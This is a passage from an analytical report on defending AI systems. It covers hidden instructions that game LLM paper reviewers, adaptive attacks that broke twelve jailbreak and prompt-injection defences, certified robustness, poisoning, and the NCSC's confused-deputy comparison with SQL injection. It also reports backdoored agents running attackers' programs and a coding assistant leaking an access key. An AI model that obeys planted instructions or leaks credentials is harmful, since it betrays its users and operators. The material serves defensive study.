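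According to the survey of LLM judges, Maloyan and Namiot got the best measured result. Their panels of seven different models cut the success rate of planted instructions to as little as 10–19%, while attackers got past single defences 32–67% of the time. Different models' errors are rarely independent, however. Shi and colleagues prepared attacks on a small open model, and 88% of those attacks also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. A panel also does little to protect against rewriting, which raised scores from every model in both studies.

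Training can make a single judge more resistant. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewing model against another model that kept producing new concealed instructions. Under attack, the reviewing model ranked papers more accurately than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. It was trained to give the same review with or without an added instruction, so this method doesn't address rewriting either.

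Human checks work better against gaming than against evasion, because an article that games the ranking successfully ends up near the top, while a comment that evades a filter is lost among thousands of others. If the news-answer service has 20 places on its front page, an editor who reads the 40 highest-graded articles will see every successful attempt. The editor should also grade a random sample of the rest, to check whether the judge's grades are drifting away from human ones and to give good articles that the judge undervalued some chance of being noticed.

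Human graders make mistakes. In an experiment at the NeurIPS conference, other reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. But these errors differ from one person to the next, so an author can't prepare one text that exploits them all.

Penalties deter gaming when the expected loss, c × L, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − c) × B, where c is the chance of being caught, L is the loss if caught and B is the benefit otherwise. Penalties are well suited to concealed instructions, because a program can compare the text a person sees with the text a model receives, and a researcher caught cheating could lose their reputation and career. Someone who sells ratings from disposable accounts loses almost nothing when a site closes one, so penalties would deter them only if the chance of being caught were very high.

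ICML 2026 penalised reviewers too. Its organisers put hidden markers in papers that would show up in a review written by a language model, then checked suspicious cases by hand. They rejected 497 papers after finding that reviewers had broken their promise not to use language models. Authors had used the same technique in 2025, but this time the organisers had authorised it.

None of this reaches an author who only rewrites, because that author has broken no rule.

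### A sound paper in clearer words

Suppose an ecologist writes up reliable results about river fish in her third language, and an AI reviewer gives the paper 4 out of 10. She has a language model rewrite it and checks every sentence against her data. The score rises to 5.5, though her methods and findings have not changed.

Whether an author has gamed the reviewer by rewriting her paper more clearly to get a higher score depends on what the conference wants the score to measure. Li and colleagues compiled criteria from the guidelines of major conferences and publishers, and clarity was one of the five that recurred. If the conference asks for clarity, her rewrite improved something the score is meant to measure. Even if the conference cares only about soundness, the reviewer may have misread the first version and scored it too low, in which case the rewrite corrected an error.

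Her gain of 1.5 points looks exactly like the gains that Yang and colleagues' program achieved. But her rewrite makes it easier for a careful reader to see what she did and where the evidence stops, so it would also make a mistake easier to find. When the program described two datasets as complementary, it gave readers no new information about the work, only a reason to stop worrying about a gap that was still there.

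A conference could score clarity and soundness separately, so that better prose would raise only the clarity score, but this may not work with current AI reviewers. In the example with the two datasets, every sub-score rose.

The conference could instead offer the same rewriting tool to every author. Polish would then no longer set papers apart, and people who write in a second or third language would gain most. But Baumann and colleagues found that rewritten papers resembled one another more than the originals did, so unusual ways of presenting research might disappear. Authors with weak results would use the tool too, and the conference would still need somebody to check each paper's evidence.

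## What a defence can and cannot guarantee

Suppose a company offers the news-answer service a filter and calls it secure. The company may mean that it tested the filter against a set of attacks and counted how many succeeded. It may mean that it has a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no change below a stated size can alter the filter's decision on a given item. Or it may mean that it limited the surrounding system so that even a fooled model can't do certain things, such as send an email.

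A test result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A certificate covers every change up to the stated size, including changes nobody has thought of, but nothing larger. A built-in limit on the model's actions holds whatever the model does, provided the ordinary code enforcing it works, but it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, replaced the original fixed attacks with adaptive ones.

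An adaptive evaluation runs in a loop. A program proposes several attacks, sends them to the defended system, and scores how close each one came to succeeding. It then uses the best ones to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran versions of this loop that used the model's gradients, a second language model rewarded for successful attacks, and an evolutionary search. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

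| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the model's input | 3 | Above 95% for all three; two had shown about 1% on fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100%; one had reported 2% on fixed attacks |
| A separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other did about as badly as no defence |

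The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept each defence's original test where they could. The attackers also had the advantage of a lot of computing power, and the program attacking the detectors received each detector's confidence score. Keeping a check secret helped only a little, since the attack on one hidden check succeeded 76% of the time even when the program had no information about it. The human attackers had less information, yet in a subset of scenarios they succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

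The study used models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 resist known attacks much better. Its lesson about testing still applies. A test can show that a defence is broken, but a defence may pass only because the attacker was weak.

Operators also have to allow for repetition. By the formula given earlier, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

over 100 independent attempts. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt has to be below about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 test attempts without a single success. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers whose attempts resemble the testers'. Because real attempts aren't independent, the true total can be lower than the formula gives, as in the Gray Swan figures, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

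### How randomised smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for a method that can be wrapped around any image classifier. For a detector with two answers, genuine and fake, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. Every colour value shifts by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
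2. Run the detector on each noisy copy and count the answers.
3. Use the more common answer as the verdict.
4. From the count, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the detector gives that answer to a noisy copy.
5. Calculate the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and

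R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

A change smaller than 0.64 cannot alter the verdict on the image. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in every colour value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

The guarantee holds because moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the detector receives much the same mixture of copies as before. In the worst case, all the detector's errors lie in the direction the attacker moves the image. Cohen and colleagues proved that even then the original answer keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the votes. A change of 0.4 could cut the share in the example from 90% to 68%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, and the guarantee ends. They also proved that the vote alone can't justify a larger radius.

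The certificate reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the cautious estimate of p is still only 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. A larger radius needs more noise, which hides more of the picture. Researchers usually accept a 0.1% chance that the estimate of p is too high, so the certificate is very slightly uncertain.

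### The best certified results for images

ImageNet, the usual large test, consists of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the share of photographs that a system classified correctly with a certificate at each radius. The figure in brackets is the same system's accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
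| Denoising before classifying, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | not reported | 22.4% (41.0%) | not reported |

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues reported the 2025 figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They cleaned each noisy copy with an image-generating model, then classified it with a second model trained to cope with the first model's worst mistakes. They tested only 100 photographs, so the true value of the 64% figure could be from about 54% to 73%.

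*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network whose scores can't change faster than a fixed rate as the image changes, so certification needs no random copies. The gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2, is a certified radius, so a gap of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64. This takes one run instead of 10,000 and has no risk of a bad sample, but the certified accuracy is much lower.

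A certificate shows only that the detector's verdict is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if the detector wrongly calls a fake genuine, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same for every similar image. The program that issues certificates can also have flaws. The paper describes a test in which a faulty program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although researchers could find altered digits within that radius that changed the model's answers.

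The certified radii are small compared with the changes real attackers make. A change of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image, moves each value by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The attack on deepfake detectors described earlier moved each value by up to 3.5% of its range. On an image of that size, those changes could add up to a distance of nearly 14, far beyond any radius in the table.

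### Certificates for text

A guarantee that covers every image within a set pixel distance of the original is little help against paraphrase, because text has no comparable measure of distance that tracks meaning. Changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Researchers therefore certify text models against a limited number of edits, which protects better against deliberate typos than against rewording.

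*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certified classifiers against edits that insert, delete or replace a character. On a collection of news items sorted by topic, it certified correct answers for only 38.80% of items against one edit and 13.93% against two. Swapping a word for a synonym usually takes more than two edits, and the synonym attack on detectors of machine-written text replaced about a fifth of the words.

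Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, reported much larger radii for a language model, Llama-3-8B. Their system hides randomly chosen tokens in a request, asks the model whether the request is harmful, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. When the system kept 70% of the tokens each time, they reported a median radius of 8 changed tokens and a score of 67.9% on a general-knowledge exam. When it kept 10%, the radius was 28 and the score 34.2%.

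The method can't guarantee radii that large. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. In the worst case it flips the model's answer on all of them, and 70% is a majority. The proof in the paper leads to the condition

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winning and losing verdicts, and ρ is the share of copies that contain none of the changed tokens. But the researchers calculated their radii from a formula with 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side. Under the condition in the proof, copies that keep 70% of the tokens certify nothing. Copies that keep 10% certify at most six changes, and at that setting the model scores little better than the 25% it would get by guessing.

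Smoothing remains attractive for language models because an operator can apply it from outside the model. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a version that works even for closed models. But provable defences for language models are scarce, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) attributes mainly to the models' size. Also, according to *CluCERT* (2025), smoothing that breaks up a text's grammar and meaning produces certificates that are ineffective against attacks that preserve the meaning.

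Certificates also exist for poisoning. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the answer with the most votes. A poisoned document can corrupt only one model, so it can reduce the leading answer's margin by at most two votes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore certifies an answer against k changed documents if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. Withstanding the 250 documents of the 2025 poisoning study would take a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. If the corpus had 260 billion tokens, each model would train on only about 520 million, far too few for a capable assistant. Written answers are harder to certify because changing one word changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

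### Adversarial training

The best-established defence without a certificate is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss near each example:

minimise the average of max loss(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current model at each step to find a harmful change to an example, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right label despite the change. The attacks therefore improve along with the model. Brau and colleagues explain that this gives no guarantee, because the program can only approximate the worst change and a stronger attack may later find one that it missed.

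Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on normal images. Many faint patterns help the model classify these images, but an attacker can alter those patterns within ε, so the model has to learn to do without them. Accuracy tends to fall further as more protection is required. LipNeXt uses a different method, but training its network for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14 similarly cut its accuracy on normal ImageNet images from 57.0% to 41.0%.

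By late 2026, adversarial training was still far from solving even the small problem of classifying CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack, reached by a model trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The trend they fitted levels off at about 90%, and getting close to that would take around 10^30 operations, a billion times as many. A better training method could make that forecast too pessimistic, but more computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap.

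When language models are trained to resist attacks, the choice of training attacks matters most. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't carry over to new ones. Training works better when it generates new attacks along the way, but only against the kinds of attack it generates. The paper-reviewing model trained against a constantly changing opponent fits this pattern, since it learned to resist concealed instructions but not skilful rewriting. Careless training can also make a detector much less useful. For example, after the pop-up detector was retrained on attack pages, it flagged most legitimate notices in the browser agent's tests.

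### Limits built into the system

An operator can also assume that the model will sometimes fail and restrict what happens when it does. One such design separates the model that plans from the model that reads. The table compares four simpler designs.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing access to private data or to actions | Theft and harmful actions after a prompt injection or through a backdoor | False or slanted answers | Doing those tasks by hand |
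| Requiring confirmation before an action | Actions that the user recognises as wrong | Harmful actions that look routine | An interruption for every action |
| Restricting sources to an approved list | Planted claims and injections on other sites | Pages on approved sites that outsiders can edit | No answer, or a thinner one, on subjects the list neglects |
| Keeping a person in the loop | Evasion and gaming that a careful reader can spot | Fakes that also fool people, and items that never reach the person | Delay, and the price of the reviewer's time |

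Removing access is the strongest of these, because no wording can make a system use a tool it doesn't have. The backdoored agents described earlier could run an attacker's program only because they had permission to issue commands. But the operator has to find every route, because an assistant with no email tool can still leak a message by putting its text in a web address it fetches.

Confirmation relies on the user's attention. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The user will approve harmless requests for about eight months before seeing a malicious one, and by then will probably be clicking without reading. Asking only about payments, deletions and messages to new recipients would keep the requests rare enough to read, but an attacker could then look for harmful actions that don't require approval.

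An approved list of sites does not protect against false content posted on those sites. The fraudsters who planted false support numbers posted some of them on university and government websites, which most lists would include. A list also excludes honest people with first-hand experience. When one research agent ignored user-written pages, graders barely noticed the loss, but some readers would.

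Human review helps only if the system sends reviewers the right items without too many false alarms. It is therefore most useful when there are few items to check and the evidence is visible, as with the top 40 articles in a ranking.

### Can any defence be complete?

The argument that no defence can be complete has four premises:

1. The system has to accept material from people whom its operator doesn't control.
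2. The right decision about that material depends on its meaning. Nobody can write a complete rule for meaning, so the operator relies on a model trained on examples.
3. A model trained on a limited number of examples will make the wrong decision on some inputs.
4. Attackers can search for those inputs, and can go on searching after the operator has chosen a defence.

It seems to follow that some attacker will eventually find an input that the system misjudges.

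Operators can avoid the first premise only by giving up much of what these systems are for. A search tool limited to a newspaper's own archive doesn't read strangers' pages, so it can't report information found only there. The second premise does not hold for narrow tasks, such as checking that a value is a date.

The third premise is hard to deny if it covers all possible inputs. However, an attacker needs an input that they can produce and that the model gets wrong, and a certificate proves that no such input exists within a certain distance of a particular image. For text, no certificate yet covers the paraphrases that attackers use.

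The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because a bad input can exist without anybody being able to find it. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but encryption is still useful because finding the key would take too long. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the search is feasible. Nasr and colleagues showed that it was feasible for 12 defences with the resources they had, which is good evidence about current methods but not a proof about future ones.

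SecurityWeek's *NIST*, which covers an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, reports that no foolproof protection currently exists. It quotes Apostol Vassilev of NIST as saying that there are theoretical problems that "simply haven't been solved yet", which leaves open whether they can be solved.

Defenders also have a reply that accepts this conclusion. They argue that security can only ever raise the attacker's cost, and that a lock is worth buying even though a locksmith can open it. If each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p, one success costs c/p on average, and the attack pays only if a success earns more than that. Suppose each attempt costs £0.10 in lost accounts and computing time. A defence that cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the cost of a success from £10 to £100. That is more than enough to deter a spammer who earns £2 from a comment, but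 not a fraudster who expects to take £1,000 from one caller.

The reply is sound, but the operator of an AI system rarely knows c or p. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how hard each defence was to break, though they noted that one well-known automated attack needs about a quarter of a million queries to find a single short text. That is a real obstacle, but an attacker can often reuse a successful text. Rewrites that beat one automated moderator beat another about half the time, so an attacker can spread the work of one search over many targets.

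Unlike these defences, encryption also lets the defender roughly double the attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, which takes almost no extra effort. Nasr and colleagues contrast the difficulty this creates with a defence that an attacker can break with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware.

How much a defence needs to raise an attacker's costs depends on the harm one successful attack can do. The news-answer service can tolerate a few spam comments a day, so a filter that makes spam unprofitable is enough. If the service could also read and send its readers' email, an attacker could send the same message to 100,000 inboxes. Even with a success rate of 0.01%, the attacker would steal the correspondence of about ten readers, who can't get their privacy back. To prevent irreversible harm like this, the operator should remove the service's access to email, or allow it only with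 limits that hold when the model fails.

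## How attacks on AI models compare with attacks on conventional software

Security engineers have a well-tested routine for dealing with flaws in conventional software. A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its developers didn't intend. A bug is a vulnerability if somebody can use it to do something the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading other people's passwords. An exploit is an input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability.

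If the news-answer service's comment form crashes when someone pastes in a very long comment, that is a bug. If an attacker can arrange the crash so that the server runs commands contained in the comment, the bug is a vulnerability and the comment is an exploit.

### PHP2Shell, from discovery to repair

Roughly 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two vulnerabilities, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

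The first vulnerability arises when a request uses too much memory, which makes PHP stop what it is doing and jump to a clean-up routine. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that this jump can come while PHP is halfway through building a data structure. The routine treats the structure as complete and acts on whatever bytes are in the unfinished part. An attacker who can influence those bytes can steer what the server does next. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released, and a later request can use or corrupt that memory.

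Developers first saw signs of the problem in 2024, after the security firm Quarkslab had spent two months auditing PHP's code. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget limited the audit to the most critical parts. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the memory problem while working through the auditors' findings. The work stalled because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as forcing changes to other people's add-ons.

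On 30 July 2026 another security firm, Calif, began a new audit using AI models (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, 2026). Twelve days later a Calif researcher showed that the old problem let an attacker run commands. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and by 18 September OpenAI and a third firm, Wiz, had found further ways to attack PHP.

The repair took about two months and required major changes to PHP's core. Everyone who knew about it agreed to an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before a set date. An embargo gives distributors time to prepare updates, so users can install a fix as soon as attackers learn of the flaw.

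This embargo failed two days early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that on 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The next morning the company Chainguard released repaired copies of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could compare these with the old version to find what had changed. PHP's developers had already brought the official release forward from 22 to 21 October.

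The patch removed both flaws, but many server owners didn't install it. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Four weeks later, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cited the firm Censys's estimate that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix. The total is uncertain, since Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of two to five million.

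Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia among those that did so.

Attackers made millions of attempts, but researchers confirmed few successes. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes the first confirmed success, a campaign mostly against firewalls. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that an exploit built for one server rarely works on another because the memory layout depends on the version of PHP, its add-ons and the website's own code. The attacker therefore has to tune the exploit each time. In Hacktron's tests, leading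 AI models did this tuning in hours, while the open models it tried failed.

The number of confirmed break-ins probably understates the harm. One form of the attack reads passwords and keys from the server's memory without running any commands, so it leaves no malicious file behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* argues that many organisations closed the incident too early, because a patch doesn't cancel stolen passwords.

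### The case for a difference in kind

Some people argue that weaknesses in AI models are a different kind of thing from PHP2Shell, so the routine of report, patch and update won't work for them. The argument has four premises:

1. Software has a specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do, and a vulnerability violates it.
2. A fault in software has a location in the code, so a developer can patch it.
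3. Software can keep data apart from instructions.
4. Developers can prove that some software is correct.

PHP2Shell let strangers run commands, which nothing in PHP's design allows, and the first flaw lay in one identifiable way of handling errors. By contrast, the operator of an automated moderator wants it to block abuse, but no document settles whether each possible comment is abusive, and no single weight makes the model miss a disguised insult.

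### Specifications in practice

Large programs rarely have a full specification either, and their developers sometimes decide what counts as a violation. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how researchers kept finding ways to corrupt memory through a PHP function that rebuilds data from saved text. In 2017, the PHP project stopped treating such bugs as security vulnerabilities, on the grounds that nobody should give the function text from untrusted sources, but the code remained just as dangerous. Google similarly excluded misleading AI answers from its reward programme.

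Security engineers often need only a partial specification, such as the short, exact rule "No stranger may run commands on this server". An operator can write equally exact rules for a system that contains a model, such as "the assistant never sends a message that the user hasn't approved". If a prompt injection makes the assistant send an unapproved message, it has clearly broken the rule.

Other failures break no rule that anyone could write in advance. When the contractor's hidden line made the news-answer service leave out the cost of the Harbour Road bridge, the answer was still true, and an operator can't list what the summary of every page must include.

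Conventional security tools have the same difficulty when they have to recognise something instead of enforcing a rule. Spammers have been evading filters for more than twenty years. Antivirus programs compare files with the fingerprints of known malicious ones, so malware writers alter their files until nothing matches. During the PHP emergency, the internet company Cloudflare began blocking requests that resembled known exploits. This helped customers who hadn't yet updated, but it couldn't be relied on to stop an exploit of a new design.

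In its *News Archive* (2026), the PHP project listed temporary settings for people who couldn't update immediately, but warned that they "do not make an installation safe". One setting blocked the confirmed attacks through a particular feature but not other variants. The response included both recognising attacks and removing the fault with an update, but only removing the fault was a complete fix. Training a model to resist attacks, or adding a detector, is much closer to the temporary settings than to the update.

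The contrast is therefore between components that enforce a rule someone can write down and components that estimate something nobody can fully define, such as whether a message is spam. Most AI systems contain both, so the contrast isn't neatly between AI and other software.

### Patching a fault and training it away

Developers who know where a fault is can repair it completely. Every possible exploit of the first PHP2Shell flaw depends on PHP leaving a data structure unfinished and then using it as if it were finished, so correcting that error stops them all.

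A disguised comment exploits no such step, because the filter's score depends on all its weights. Adjusting them to catch one disguise also changes the scores of other comments. Developers can measure how well the adjustment works, but they can't show that it will catch disguises they haven't seen. Adjustments can also cause new errors, as when the retrained pop-up detector began to flag legitimate notices.

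An objection to this premise is that patching is less straightforward than it sounds. PHP's developers had known of the memory problem for two years before they fixed it. A patch also fixes one flaw without changing the programming habits that produced it. On 19 November the PHP project fixed another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Several involved the use of memory that PHP had already released, the same type of mistake as the second PHP2Shell flaw.

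That weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it, because the November flaws were new faults in new places in the code and each could be patched separately, whereas an attacker who rewords a blocked comment is using the same weakness again.

Model developers also have repairs, which suit different problems:

- Retraining can remove a poisoned document's influence if the developer knows which document to leave out. It takes far more computing than editing a few lines of code, and it may shift behaviour that was fine before.
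- Rolling back means returning to an earlier version. This works if the new version introduced the problem, for instance through a poisoned set of post-training examples, but it does nothing about evasion if the older version was just as easy to fool.
- Wrapping means putting ordinary code around the model. If the news-answer service may show only telephone numbers that appear on a list the operator has checked, no planted page can get a fraudster's number into an answer, however persuasive the page is. This is as complete as a patch, but it covers only telephone numbers.

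Companies that run a model on their own servers can replace it for every customer in one step, while a PHP patch has to reach millions of separate servers. Outsiders also can't compare the old and new weights to find out what the company repaired, whereas attackers could do this with Chainguard's early release. But customers can't check the repair either. Developers of open-weight models can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

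Attackers, however, may find it easier to reuse an attack on a model than one on conventional software. PHP2Shell exploits needed tuning for each server, partly because modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory every time a program runs. A model's weights are not shuffled this way, and thousands of businesses may use the same ones. Attacks made against one model often work on a different one, as the disguised posts and pop-ups did. Operators word their instructions to the model differently, which changes an attack's success rate, but they rarely vary the wording to make attacks harder to reuse.

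### SQL injection and the boundary a model lacks

The third premise has the strongest support. It rests on a comparison with SQL injection, perhaps the best understood vulnerability in web security.

Many websites keep their information in a database and control it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the news-answer service lets readers search for articles by author. A careless programmer writes a command that requests published articles by a given author, and has the program paste in whatever the reader types as the name. Quotation marks in the command mark where the name begins and ends. If the reader types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. The reader might then receive unpublished articles or the list of subscribers. This works because the database receives the command as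 one string of characters, with nothing to mark which of them the programmer wrote.

A parameterised query prevents this by sending the two parts separately:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go.
2. The database works out the structure of the command, which is now fixed.
3. The program sends the name the reader typed.
4. The database compares that text with the authors' names.

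In a parameterized search for an author, the database treats any SQL the reader types as a name and finds no match. The programmer doesn't need to anticipate any particular attack, because nothing the reader types can become part of the command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C argued against comparing the two attacks, a comparison that NIST's taxonomy makes. He accepted that they look alike but worried that experienced web developers would expect a remedy as complete as the parameterised query, which enforces a separation between commands and values that databases already have. A language model has no such separation, so training it to rank its instructions, or marking which text is data, can only try to add one.

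David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, proposed a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. For example, a printing service may be able to write to every folder on a shared computer. If a user who isn't allowed to change the payroll file asks the service to save a document under that file's name, the service overwrites the payroll. The usual remedy is for the service to check each request against the requester's permissions.

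That remedy requires knowing who requested an action. When the news-answer service combines a reader's question with three web pages, no record shows that a particular action came from the contractor's page. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He therefore recommends that developers limit the damage with ordinary code, and that they not use a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

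He recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant that has just read a stranger's message could then do only what the stranger could do, which excludes searching the rest of the inbox. The rule is strict, but the user could still give the next task to a fresh copy of the model that hadn't read the message.

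He also advises operators to log the model's failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor defence, since an attacker can always reword the instruction.

His argument is about how current models work and doesn't prove that no other design is possible. ASIDE goes some way towards a different design by marking data reliably, but a model, unlike a database, still needs training to treat a name as data.

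Parameterised queries haven't ended SQL injection. On 31 July 2026, a notice from France's computer emergency team, listed by CIRCL, reported that some newly discovered flaws in PHP itself allowed such attacks. Cisco reports that the maintainers of CWE, a catalogue of types of software weakness, have added AI-related examples to its entry on SQL injection. An application can recreate the vulnerability if it runs database commands written by a language model without checking them.

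SQL injection persists even though it has an effective remedy, the parameterised query. A website that falls to SQL injection today usually belongs to someone who didn't apply that remedy. The history does support one of David C's warnings. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, yet by his account the attacks peaked around 2010, after many developers had built SQL into their websites without protecting them. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

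People, like AI models, can't reliably separate information from instructions. A bank clerk who takes a call from somebody posing as a manager may move money because the voice sounds right. Banks therefore require a second signature for large payments and have staff call back on a known number. Operators can protect a model in the same way, so this weakness alone is no reason to reject it.

A fraudster can try only a limited number of clerks in a day, and a clerk who was suspicious of one call will be more careful with the next. A model, by contrast, starts each conversation with the same weights and no memory of earlier attempts, unless the operator adds memory or monitoring.

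### How much software anyone has proved correct

In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires on every input.

This premise is true of very little of the software in use. The specialists who audited PHP had the resources to read only its most critical code, and their audit didn't establish that the memory problem was exploitable. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so a flawless operating system will still run a website that is open to attack because its programmer pasted readers' text into database commands.

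Models also have proofs, called certificates, but these show only that a verdict is stable. Researchers could write down what each function of the seL4 kernel must do, but they can't prove that a moderation model's verdict is right because nobody has a formal definition of an abusive comment. A designer who wants proof should therefore move as many decisions as possible into ordinary code, which can guarantee a rule such as "only these five addresses" and which a person can check.

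### Ordinary flaws in AI systems

Attackers don't have to fool a model if they can break into the software around it. AI systems contain web servers, databases and code from hundreds of outside projects. If the news-answer service ran on PHP, it would have been as exposed to PHP2Shell as any other PHP website.

Model files are a less obvious way to attack a system. A saved model should be a long list of numbers, but some file formats can also contain instructions that the loading program carries out as it rebuilds the model. Anyone who loads a file that an attacker has altered then runs the attacker's code before using the model. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor.

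Attacks on packages, the ready-made components that programmers download, have done more documented damage. In 2026, attackers twice planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets an application send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. In March they seem to have got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner (ITPro, *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*). The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers of people who installed the package. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites an analysis that linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

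LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release process, with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The second attack came on 21 October, the day of the PHP patch. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was accurate, since a digital signature shows that a file came from the developer's system.

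According to Help Net Security's report, which drew on LiteLLM's initial statement, the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release, and a third to delete records that investigators would have wanted. Two-person approval failed because the attacker controlled both people's accounts. LiteLLM later corrected parts of its statement, but not the main point that the attacker had taken over the release process.

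The access keys had apparently come from the logs of an internal system that was open to the internet. LiteLLM had also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, include a user's access key in its output, which the system might then log. An AI tool may therefore have helped expose the keys without anyone having to trick it.

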